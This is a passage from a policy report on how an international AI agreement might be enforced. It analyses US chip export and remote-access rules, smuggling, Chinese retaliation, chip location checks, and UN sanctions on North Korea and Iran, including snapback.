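Exporters have to find out who rents the chips they sell. They must obtain the data centre's records of its checks on customers, including whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls those customers. If the data centre refuses, the law presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. The checks also extend to the customers' own clients. If a data centre rents to a Thai company that trains models for a Chinese one, for example, this counts as access for the Chinese company.

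Chip sellers enforce these controls much as banks enforce FATF's standards. A seller that can't tell who is behind a small Malaysian data centre may refuse the sale, as a bank closes an account that isn't worth the risk. But the seller knows far less than a bank, which handles every payment, because the seller relies on paperwork from a customer that wants more chips.

The data centre's operator knows more, including who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and roughly how much data passes between them. Thousands of chips working steadily for weeks are probably training a model, since use of a finished model rises and falls with demand. But the operator usually can't see what a model is learning. That makes it hard to check use of the rule's one notable exception, which allows unlimited computing power for systems that only rank or suggest products and content, such as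 an online shop's recommendation system. The exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS, but confirming that the customer runs nothing else would require a closer look at its work.

The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the limit, its owner needs a licence, even if somebody else imported the chips. Operators that were already doing this before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. The law firms that analysed the text agree that the delay applies only to these existing services, although The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* says the whole rule takes effect after 90 days.

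The new control does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have never left the country. National Law Review notes that a Chinese company could therefore still rent computing power there. The computing would then remain within reach of American officials, and American companies would receive the rent.

#### Countries and chip designers

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports each shipment to BIS, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore without the licence that a Singaporean competitor would need.

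BIS will judge applications partly by how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with American investigators. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reports that governments which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. This looks a lot like jurisdictional certification backed by decentralized market sanctions, except that a single government writes the standard, judges compliance and imposes the penalty, and it assesses a country's export controls.

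The rule is also meant to stop Chinese companies from designing their own chips and having foreign factories make them. TSMC had already unknowingly made more than two million chip components for Huawei's AI processors, according to one estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group. In January 2025 BIS told factories to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise, and a BIS notice of April 2026 lists the ways to overcome that presumption. The November rule narrows these options. A factory now needs a licence to ship certain advanced chips anywhere in the world unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer meets set criteria, which include having its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of favoured countries.

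#### Doubts about the law

BIS may lack the authority for parts of the rule. It had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that BIS implied it needed the law by asking for it. The firm also sees signs of a split within the government, because BIS described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

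BIS also claims that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. Its rule of that year required a licence for chips "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters, and BIS now interprets that phrase to cover a data centre that provides more than half of its computing power to a Chinese company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS is inviting companies that read the rule more narrowly to report themselves, but the Straits Times describes the rentals as legal until 16 November. Companies that relied on the narrower reading have a fair complaint, and foreign governments have another reason to doubt that the meaning of American rules will stay the same.

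### Signatories that still need permission

The San Francisco Declaration, the non-binding pledge on AI supply chains, came out the day before BIS released its rule. The United States signed it with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. All belong to Pax Silica, an American initiative that began in December 2025 to reduce what the State Department calls "coercive dependencies" on suppliers. According to VOA, the signatories also called for coordinated action against economic coercion and promised to protect ports, energy and computer networks. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, objected to closed, exclusive groupings in AI.

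Signing did not exempt a country from the licence rules. Singapore joined the declaration and a day later was on the list of countries with a higher risk of diversion. Its government said that it was studying the measure and looking for ways to secure "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. BIS intends to rate countries on their cooperation, but no one rates the United States on its own. Singapore's police are investigating servers that may have contained smuggled chips, and its home affairs ministry said that American investigators had done little to help despite repeated requests.

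Israel can still buy chips without the new licence. But according to Holland & Knight, Israeli chip designers need individual approval from BIS before a foreign factory can freely ship their chips, because Israel is outside the group of countries whose designers can qualify by meeting set criteria. Designers without that approval face immediate disruption.

The United States has treated the UAE much better. In July BIS moved it into the same country group as close American allies. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) explains that exports still need a licence, except to the Emirati government and approved companies. The approved companies include eight American companies and two Emirati ones, G42 and Core42. Holland & Knight lists the licence requirement among the November changes, while Greenberg Traurig attributes it to the July rule.

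*US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports the Commerce Department's reasons for easing exports to the UAE. The UAE had helped the United States against Iran, including during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February. It was also America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and had investments worth more than $1 trillion in the United States. BIS also cited the country's commitment to preventing diversion, but not how it regulates AI.

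G42 and Core42 will lose their automatic approval on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or get a new approval from BIS. The rule does not define what becoming an American company involves, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). June Park, a political economist quoted there, expects the "gray area" to last as long as the United States sees commercial interest and no evidence of risk.

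Discretion benefits the supplier. BIS can act on secret intelligence, respond within weeks to a new way of evading the controls, and reward help that no published standard would anticipate. A fixed standard would also let a country do the minimum and then demand its chips. But a government that depends on American discretion learns to offer military bases, investment and diplomatic support instead of better AI regulation. Proposals for chip clubs would require the United States to give up much of this discretion, and nothing it did between 2022 and 2026 suggests that it wants to.

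### What reached China, and what China makes

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 report for CNAS that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even the lowest figure is more than ten times the new rental limit. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips entered China in the three months after the United States blocked the H20. American prosecutors have proved much less smuggling than these reports describe. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s.

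A range that wide makes it hard to tell whether enforcement is improving. More prosecutions could mean better policing or more smuggling. Inspectors under an AI agreement would not know within a factor of ten how many undeclared chips to look for.

China also makes its own chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. A 910C's rated speed is about 80 percent of an H100's, so that many would equal about 480,000 H100s, or fewer if the chips are less efficient in practice. The 600,000 figure is a target, and Huawei does not publish its actual output.

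Those numbers are small compared with Nvidia's output but large enough to matter for enforcing a treaty. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports the controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's chips would supply about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026. But 480,000 H100s running at the efficiency assumed above could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about six days. If Huawei came anywhere near its target, chip denial could no longer stop China from training a model of that size, though it could still keep China from training as many models or serving as many users as American companies.

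### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models, which anyone can download, lagged by four to eight months. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese.

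It is unclear how much of that lag the controls caused, because we can't observe how China would have done with unlimited chips. American companies were already ahead before October 2022, and they had more money and many of the top researchers. Chinese developers have stockpiled, rented and smuggled chips, and they learn from American models and published research, which chip controls don't restrict.

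Defenders of the controls can cite Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem but that the bans on advanced chips were. McGuire argues that the gap in computing power will keep growing as Nvidia improves faster than Huawei. A chip shortage may also affect a company's best model less than it affects how many people can use that model or how many experiments the company's researchers can run.

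Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent and that Chinese rivals had gained the talent and motivation to catch up. Nvidia also lobbied against the November rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire. The company stood to lose billions of dollars in sales, but that doesn't disprove its argument that the controls give Chinese rivals a reason to catch up.

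The two sides disagree partly because they want different things from the controls. A seven-month lead may be very useful to a company or an army, but seven months would be only a short delay for a model that an agreement was meant to prevent.

### Partners in denial, and China's rare earths

The United States could not have kept up the ban alone for long, because it needed the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean suppliers of chipmaking machines and memory to limit their sales to China too. Japan's equipment controls started in July 2023 and the first Dutch ones in September, nine and 11 months after the American rule. Dutch licences issued earlier stayed valid until the end of that year. Chinese factories bought what they could, and in the first quarter of 2024 China accounted for 49 percent of ASML's machine sales. The United States did not restrict exports of the advanced memory that AI chips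 need until December 2024, after Chinese companies had spent months stockpiling it.

Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed the San Francisco Declaration, although chip denial depends on them more than on most of the countries that did. Both apply controls anyway. The Dutch and Japanese governments acted partly under American pressure and partly because they share some American fears about China's military. Countries enforcing an AI agreement would have to persuade these governments to keep bearing the cost of controls in response to a breach that might not threaten them directly.

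China has retaliated against American trade measures by restricting mineral exports. In December 2024, the day after the United States tightened its chip rules, China banned exports to it of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. China also mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, and refines almost all of some of them. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in response to Trump's tariffs. Within weeks some carmakers ran short of magnets, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week.

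Under this pressure, the United States lifted a new restriction on chip design software that summer as part of a trade truce, and then allowed H20 sales again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 decision was part of the deal over magnets.

On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses at least half owned by those companies. China responded on 9 October with rare-earth controls that would have applied to products made in other countries, and Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. After Trump met Xi on 30 October, both governments suspended their new rules for a year. K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) confirms that the American suspension came out of the trade negotiations. BIS has since extended the suspension, according to PolicyRisk's *Three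 Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026).

China's response to the chip controls is the clearest evidence so far of what a great power can do when suppliers sanction it. China could not veto the controls, but its retaliation was damaging enough that the United States withdrew some of them. Nvidia's newest chips remain banned, however, and BIS issued the remote access rule days before a summit with Xi. Retaliation seems to have worked best against measures that were new and easy to suspend.

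China's mineral controls would threaten a smaller member of a chip club more than the United States, which could answer them with tariffs and threats of its own. If Japan or the Netherlands enforced an AI agreement that the United States had abandoned, it would face the same mineral shortage with much less bargaining power.

### Checking where a chip is

Most of these controls would be easier to enforce if suppliers could locate their chips. The United States has reportedly hidden tracking devices in some shipments, according to The Tech Portal. These devices can help investigators follow a suspicious delivery, but they don't monitor a chip throughout its working life.

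Nvidia has built software that can. Reuters reported in December 2025 that customers could choose to install it, starting with the Blackwell generation of chips, and that it estimates location from the time a chip takes to answer a message from a server. The method relies on the speed of light. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

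greatest possible distance (km) = 100 × round-trip time (ms)

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 kilometres of that server. It can't be in Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometres away and would take at least 45 milliseconds. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. A slow answer therefore proves little, so a supplier needs servers fairly close to where its chips are supposed to be. The chip also has to sign its answer with a secret key that nobody can copy to another device.

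None of this helps if a chip's owner doesn't install the software or disconnects the chip, though a failure to respond could prompt an inspection. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed compulsory location checks for exported chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained tracking or remote shutdown features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, but a compulsory location check would give Chinese buyers another reason to prefer Huawei.

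Location checks also can't detect remote access, which the November rule addresses. A chip in Malaysia would pass every check even if a company in Hangzhou were using it. Detecting this requires examining the data centre's customers, and the best evidence comes from the country where the centre is located. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could compare those figures with what the operators tell their suppliers about the customers they serve.

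## Security Council sanctions on North Korea and Iran

Japan and the Netherlands joined the American chip controls months late, and only the Security Council had the authority to order them to act sooner. The Council has used this authority since 2006 to impose sanctions on North Korea and Iran over their nuclear programmes, and other governments have added their own sanctions.

### What a Council decision adds

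Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges every member to carry out Council measures, even if it has no quarrel with the target. This duty also gives governments a defence if the target challenges their sanctions. Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over other treaty obligations, and the WTO agreements on goods and services exempt action that a member takes to meet its Charter obligations on peace and security. A government carrying out a Council decision would only have to point to the decision, whereas Russia had to show that an emergency existed when Ukraine challenged its transit ban at the WTO.

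The Council has backed some of its sanctions with force. In 1966 it authorized Britain to stop tankers from delivering oil for the breakaway colony of Southern Rhodesia, and in 1990 it let navies halt ships that were breaking the embargo on Iraq. It has not authorized force to back its sanctions on North Korea, and navies may search a suspicious North Korean cargo at sea only if the country whose flag the ship flies consents.

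The Council has no customs officers, so each government has to apply the sanctions through its own laws. A government that neglects to do so faces no automatic penalty.

### North Korea, 2006 to 2017

North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later. By the end of 2017 it had passed ten sanctions resolutions, all unanimously. The table leaves out two that mainly added names to the list of sanctioned people and organizations.

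| Resolution | What prompted it | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1718 (October 2006) | First nuclear test | Bans on heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxury goods; asset freezes |
| 1874 (June 2009) | Second nuclear test | Ban on almost all arms trade; a panel of experts |
| 2094 (March 2013) | Third nuclear test | Limits on banking and cash transfers |
| 2270 (March 2016) | Fourth nuclear test | Inspection of all cargo; ban on coal and iron exports, with broad exceptions |
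| 2321 (November 2016) | Fifth nuclear test | Yearly cap on coal exports |
| 2371 (August 2017) | Long-range missile tests | Complete ban on coal, iron and seafood exports |
| 2375 (September 2017) | Sixth nuclear test | Ban on textile exports; limits on oil imports |
| 2397 (December 2017) | Another long-range missile test | Refined oil capped at 500,000 barrels a year; workers abroad to go home by the end of 2019 |

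For ten years the Council mainly targeted weapons and luxuries, and North Korea's ordinary trade with China continued. The resolutions of 2016 and 2017 targeted the whole economy. China, which bought most of North Korea's exports, voted for these resolutions and at first largely applied them. North Korea's recorded exports fell from $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $240 million in 2018, according to the South Korean trade agency KOTRA.

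The loss evidently hurt North Korea, because when Kim Jong Un met Donald Trump in Hanoi in February 2019, he offered to dismantle nuclear facilities at Yongbyon in return for relief from five of the resolutions passed in 2016 and 2017. Trump turned down the offer.

Recorded trade also overstates the damage from sanctions, because it leaves out smuggling. The UN's expert panel, citing a member government, reported that North Korea exported about $370 million of coal in the first eight months of 2019. That is more than its recorded exports of all goods for the whole year.

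The sanctions didn't stop North Korea's weapons programme. The country carried out five more nuclear tests after the first resolution. It also fired more than 120 ballistic missiles between 2006 and 2017, according to the first report of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of governments that later took over some of the panel's work. The programme might have grown faster without sanctions, but no one can measure by how much.

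### The end of the UN panel

The Council's unanimity on North Korean sanctions broke down in May 2022, when China and Russia vetoed an American draft resolution to tighten them after new missile tests. Russia had invaded Ukraine three months earlier and would soon buy North Korean ammunition.

The sanctions on North Korea have no expiry date, so Russia could not end them with a veto. But the panel that monitored them needed a new mandate every year, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. Russia had also wanted the sanctions themselves to need regular renewal, which would have let it end them with a veto. The panel's mandate expired on 30 April 2024, according to the *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, an independent organization that follows the Council.

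In October 2024 the G7 countries, Australia, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea set up the MSMT. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) describes it as a voluntary group. It has published three reports:

- In May 2025 it reported that North Korea had sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles, nine million artillery shells and rockets, and more than 11,000 troops, according to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea’s troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*. Russia sent back fuel and weapons.
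- Its second report, on cybercrime, estimated that North Korea stole $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*.
- MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) covers workers abroad. The 11 governments' joint statement, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026), puts their number at 35,600 to 101,280, almost all in China and Russia, and their earnings in 2025 at $450 million to $800 million. Russia disguises some of them as students.

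The 2025 estimates for theft and labour total $2.1 billion to $2.45 billion. North Korea lost about $2.6 billion a year in recorded exports between 2016 and 2018, so it may have replaced most of that income. The comparison is rough because hackers lose some of what they steal when they launder it, and mining coal and making textiles also cost money.

The MSMT's highest estimate for overseas workers is almost three times its lowest, though The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026) gives only the top of the range. According to the statement, workers in Russia earn about $7,500 a year on average. At that rate, 35,600 workers would bring in $267 million, well below the MSMT's minimum for all workers, so either there are more workers than that or some earn much more.

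#### What the team cannot do

The MSMT uses its members' intelligence and public sources, and acknowledges that it cannot verify all the media reports it relies on. Before publishing the labour report, it notified 35 countries and gave them a chance to respond, which was fair, but none had a duty to answer. The UN panel included experts from China and Russia, so its findings carried some weight with governments that distrust the United States. By contrast, the MSMT's members are all American allies or close partners, and North Korea calls its reports illegal meddling.

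The team also has no sanctions of its own, though its members can impose them nationally. In October 2026, 11 countries and the EU issued a joint statement welcoming new American, Australian and EU measures over North Korean cyber operations and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). The members can do little about the factories in China and Russia that employ most of these workers.

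Outsiders can evidently continue monitoring sanctions after a veto, though with less access and authority. But the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) checks compliance with resolutions that China and Russia voted for. An AI certifying body that avoided the Council from the start would have no such resolutions to cite.

### How Iran came to negotiate

The Council demanded in July 2006 that Iran stop enriching uranium and imposed its first sanctions that December. Three more rounds, the last in June 2010, banned Iran from exporting arms, banned sales of heavy weapons to Iran, and froze the assets of more companies and officials. The Council never forbade anyone to buy Iranian oil, which earned most of Iran's foreign income.

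The United States and the EU restricted Iran's banking and oil sales outside the Council. In late 2011, the US Congress threatened to cut off foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank from the US financial system, but exempted countries that were significantly reducing their purchases of Iranian oil. In March 2012, the payments network SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks on the EU's orders, and in July the EU stopped buying Iranian oil. Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.1 million in 2013, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Iran signed an interim nuclear deal in November 2013 and the full agreement in July 2015.

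Writers disagree about whether the sanctions brought about the deal with Iran. In *The Art of Sanctions* (2017), Richard Nephew, who helped design the American measures and negotiated with Iran, argues that economic pain contributed to the deal but that the United States also had to offer terms Iran could accept. Trita Parsi argues in *Losing an Enemy* (2017) that the breakthrough came when American officials accepted in secret talks that Iran could keep enriching some uranium. He points out that Iran kept adding centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, throughout the years of pressure. It had a few hundred in 2006 and about 19,000 in 2013.

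Both accounts fit the dates, because the oil sanctions and the American concession came within about a year of each other. The Council's sanctions seem less likely to have been the direct cause, since Iran had endured them for years without giving way. But they made the other measures easier to adopt. In the preamble to its 2010 resolution, the Council noted a possible link between Iran's energy income and its nuclear work, and within months the EU, Japan and South Korea went beyond the resolution. A coalition that wanted to bar a country's AI products without the Council would need to find such support elsewhere.

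### Snapback

The 2015 agreement promised Iran relief from Council sanctions. If Iran then cheated, Russia or China could have vetoed new ones. The negotiators solved this problem in Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, with a procedure known as snapback:

1. One of the countries in the deal notifies the Council that another isn't meeting its commitments to a significant degree.
2. The Council votes within 30 days on a resolution to *keep the sanctions lifted*. If no member proposes one, the Council's president has to.
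3. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions return.

A veto in this vote can only help bring the sanctions back. Snapback is therefore enforcement by default, like the strong version of the IAIO, but it has the legal force of a Council decision.

The United States tried to use the snapback procedure in August 2020, two years after President Trump withdrew the country from the Iran nuclear deal. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members disputed its right to do so, and the attempt failed. The deal prevented members from vetoing the return of sanctions but did not settle who could start the process.

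Britain, France and Germany were still in the deal when they gave notice on 28 August 2025. They called Iran's violations "clear and deliberate", according to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. On 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. It needed nine votes, so it failed without a veto. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, France cited IAEA reports that Iran had exceeded every limit in the deal. China answered that the United States had caused the crisis by leaving the deal and cutting Iran off from its economic benefits.

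Snapback doesn't require an independent body to find a breach. The British representative said a notification was enough if the country sending it believed there was significant non-performance. This makes snapback fast and hard to block, but also makes a false or self-serving accusation as effective as a true one.

A week later, on 26 September, Russia and China failed to get a six-month delay, again by four votes to nine, according to United Nations records. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

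#### Sanctions that two permanent members do not recognize

Russia and China say that snapback never restored the sanctions. They argued that the three European countries had lost the right to trigger it by siding with the United States after it left the deal, keeping some of their own sanctions and skipping earlier steps in the dispute process, according to Security Council Report (2025). In their view, all the Council's sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire. The UN Secretariat disagrees and has restored the sanctions list, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

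The Council's votes on Iran since the notification show how much depends on the wording of the question.

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Keep sanctions lifted | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed, so sanctions returned |
| 26 September 2025 | Delay the decision by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed |
| March 2026 | Hold a meeting on the sanctions committee | 11 | 2 | 2 | Passed, because the veto doesn't apply to procedure |
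| June 2026 | Hold another such meeting | 11 | 2 | 2 | Passed |
| 17 September 2026 | Extend the expert panel for a year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed by China and Russia |

Snapback restored the committee that runs the sanctions on Iran and the panel that monitors them. But the committee works by consensus, so Russia and China can block almost anything it tries to do. They have blocked new names for the sanctions list and all eight experts proposed for the panel, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). The dispute has also kept the Council from agreeing on this year's chairs for its other committees.

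The Iran committee still had no chair when China and Russia vetoed the panel's extension, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). After the vote, France's ambassador said his country would study how to enforce the sanctions, and one possibility was a team outside the UN like the MSMT, according to Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions*. Two weeks later, the United States was pushing for such a body, according to Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

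The 2015 negotiators protected the sanctions on Iran from a veto, but a veto could still block the administration of those sanctions. An AI agreement that copied snapback would also need to say in advance who appoints the inspectors and how long they serve. Even then, a government that disputes the whole procedure could keep trading.

The restored Security Council sanctions ban arms deals with Iran, freeze assets abroad and again forbid it to enrich uranium. Nobody can yet say what they have achieved. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and American ships were blockading its ports by June, so any economic effect of the sanctions can't be separated from the effects of the war and the blockade.

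Inspectors have also lost access. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran later said it would suspend a new agreement with the IAEA because the sanctions had returned, according to Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The agency last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, at about 440 kilograms, and hasn't been able to verify it since the strikes. In September 2026 its board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The referral was largely symbolic because of the Russian and Chinese vetoes, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*.

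### How often sanctions work

North Korea and Iran might be unusually stubborn, but the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a research group led by Thomas Biersteker and Sue Eckert, studied UN sanctions more broadly. Its results appear in *Targeted Sanctions* (2016), edited by Biersteker, Eckert and Marcos Tourinho. The group divided the UN's targeted sanctions since 1991 into 63 episodes, starting a new one whenever the Council significantly changed its approach to a country. Case specialists then judged whether each episode met its aims and how much the sanctions had contributed to the result.

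The sanctions changed the target's behaviour in about 10 percent of the episodes. In a little over a quarter, they limited what the target could do, for example by making weapons harder to buy, and they succeeded at signalling disapproval about as often. These figures are expert judgements, and governments usually applied other pressure at the same time. The Council also tends to take up hard cases, so the same sanctions might work more often against an ordinary trading country.

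Studies of all kinds of sanctions report higher success rates. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues counted at least partial success in 34 percent of 174 cases in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007). In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He thought that in most of the others, force had decided the outcome, the target had never really given in, or the case didn't count as economic sanctions.

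Hufbauer and colleagues also found that broad coalitions did no better than countries acting with little help. One reason may be that governments look for partners mainly when the target is difficult. In *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (2009), Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan found instead that multilateral sanctions worked more often. They used a newer collection of almost 900 cases from 1971 to 2000 that included threats as well as imposed sanctions. Including threats matters because older studies tended to miss cases in which a country gave in before sanctions were imposed.

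Daniel Drezner's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000) helps explain the difference. He found that coalitions failed mostly because members drifted away after sanctions began, and that they held together better with the support of an international organization. This suggests that a body like the IAIO could help keep a coalition together without being the Security Council. But the cases in these studies rarely involve a target as large as China or the United States, so their success rates are a poor guide to the most important AI case.

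### Whether states may act without the Council

China, Russia and many developing countries object to economic sanctions that the Council hasn't approved. They argue that the Charter leaves it to the Council to decide when to coerce a state, and that powerful countries otherwise become judges in their own disputes. The General Assembly declared in 1970 that no state may use economic measures to force another to give up its sovereign rights. It regularly condemns "unilateral coercive measures", usually with more than 120 countries in favour and about 50, mostly Western, against. In 2016 China and Russia jointly objected that national sanctions that go beyond the Council's can undermine them, which applies to the Iranian oil embargo.

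These Assembly resolutions are not binding, and the main court ruling favours states that impose economic measures. Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1984, and its complaints eventually covered cuts in aid and sugar imports, followed by a full trade embargo. The court held in 1986 that these measures did not break the general rule against interfering in another country's affairs. A state may stop trading with another when it likes unless a treaty commits it to continue. However, the court found that the embargo broke a friendship treaty between the two countries.

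The objectors use economic pressure themselves. Russia banned most Western food imports in 2014 in response to sanctions over Ukraine, and China has restricted mineral exports. Both can call these measures retaliation, but using them makes it harder to argue that international custom forbids them, because custom depends partly on what states do.

A country that refuses to sell its own chips or to admit uncertified AI products has a fairly strong legal position, provided it can answer a complaint under trade law. Penalizing third countries for trading with a sanctioned country is more contested. The EU considers some American sanctions of this kind unlawful, and since 2018 it has forbidden European companies to comply with certain ones on Iran. The strong version of the IAIO would also penalize third countries, by withdrawing the certificate of any member that kept trading with an uncertified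 country. Members would have accepted that rule when they joined, so its penalties would be easier to defend than the American ones. A country that never joined could still complain that other governments were using access to their markets to dictate its laws.
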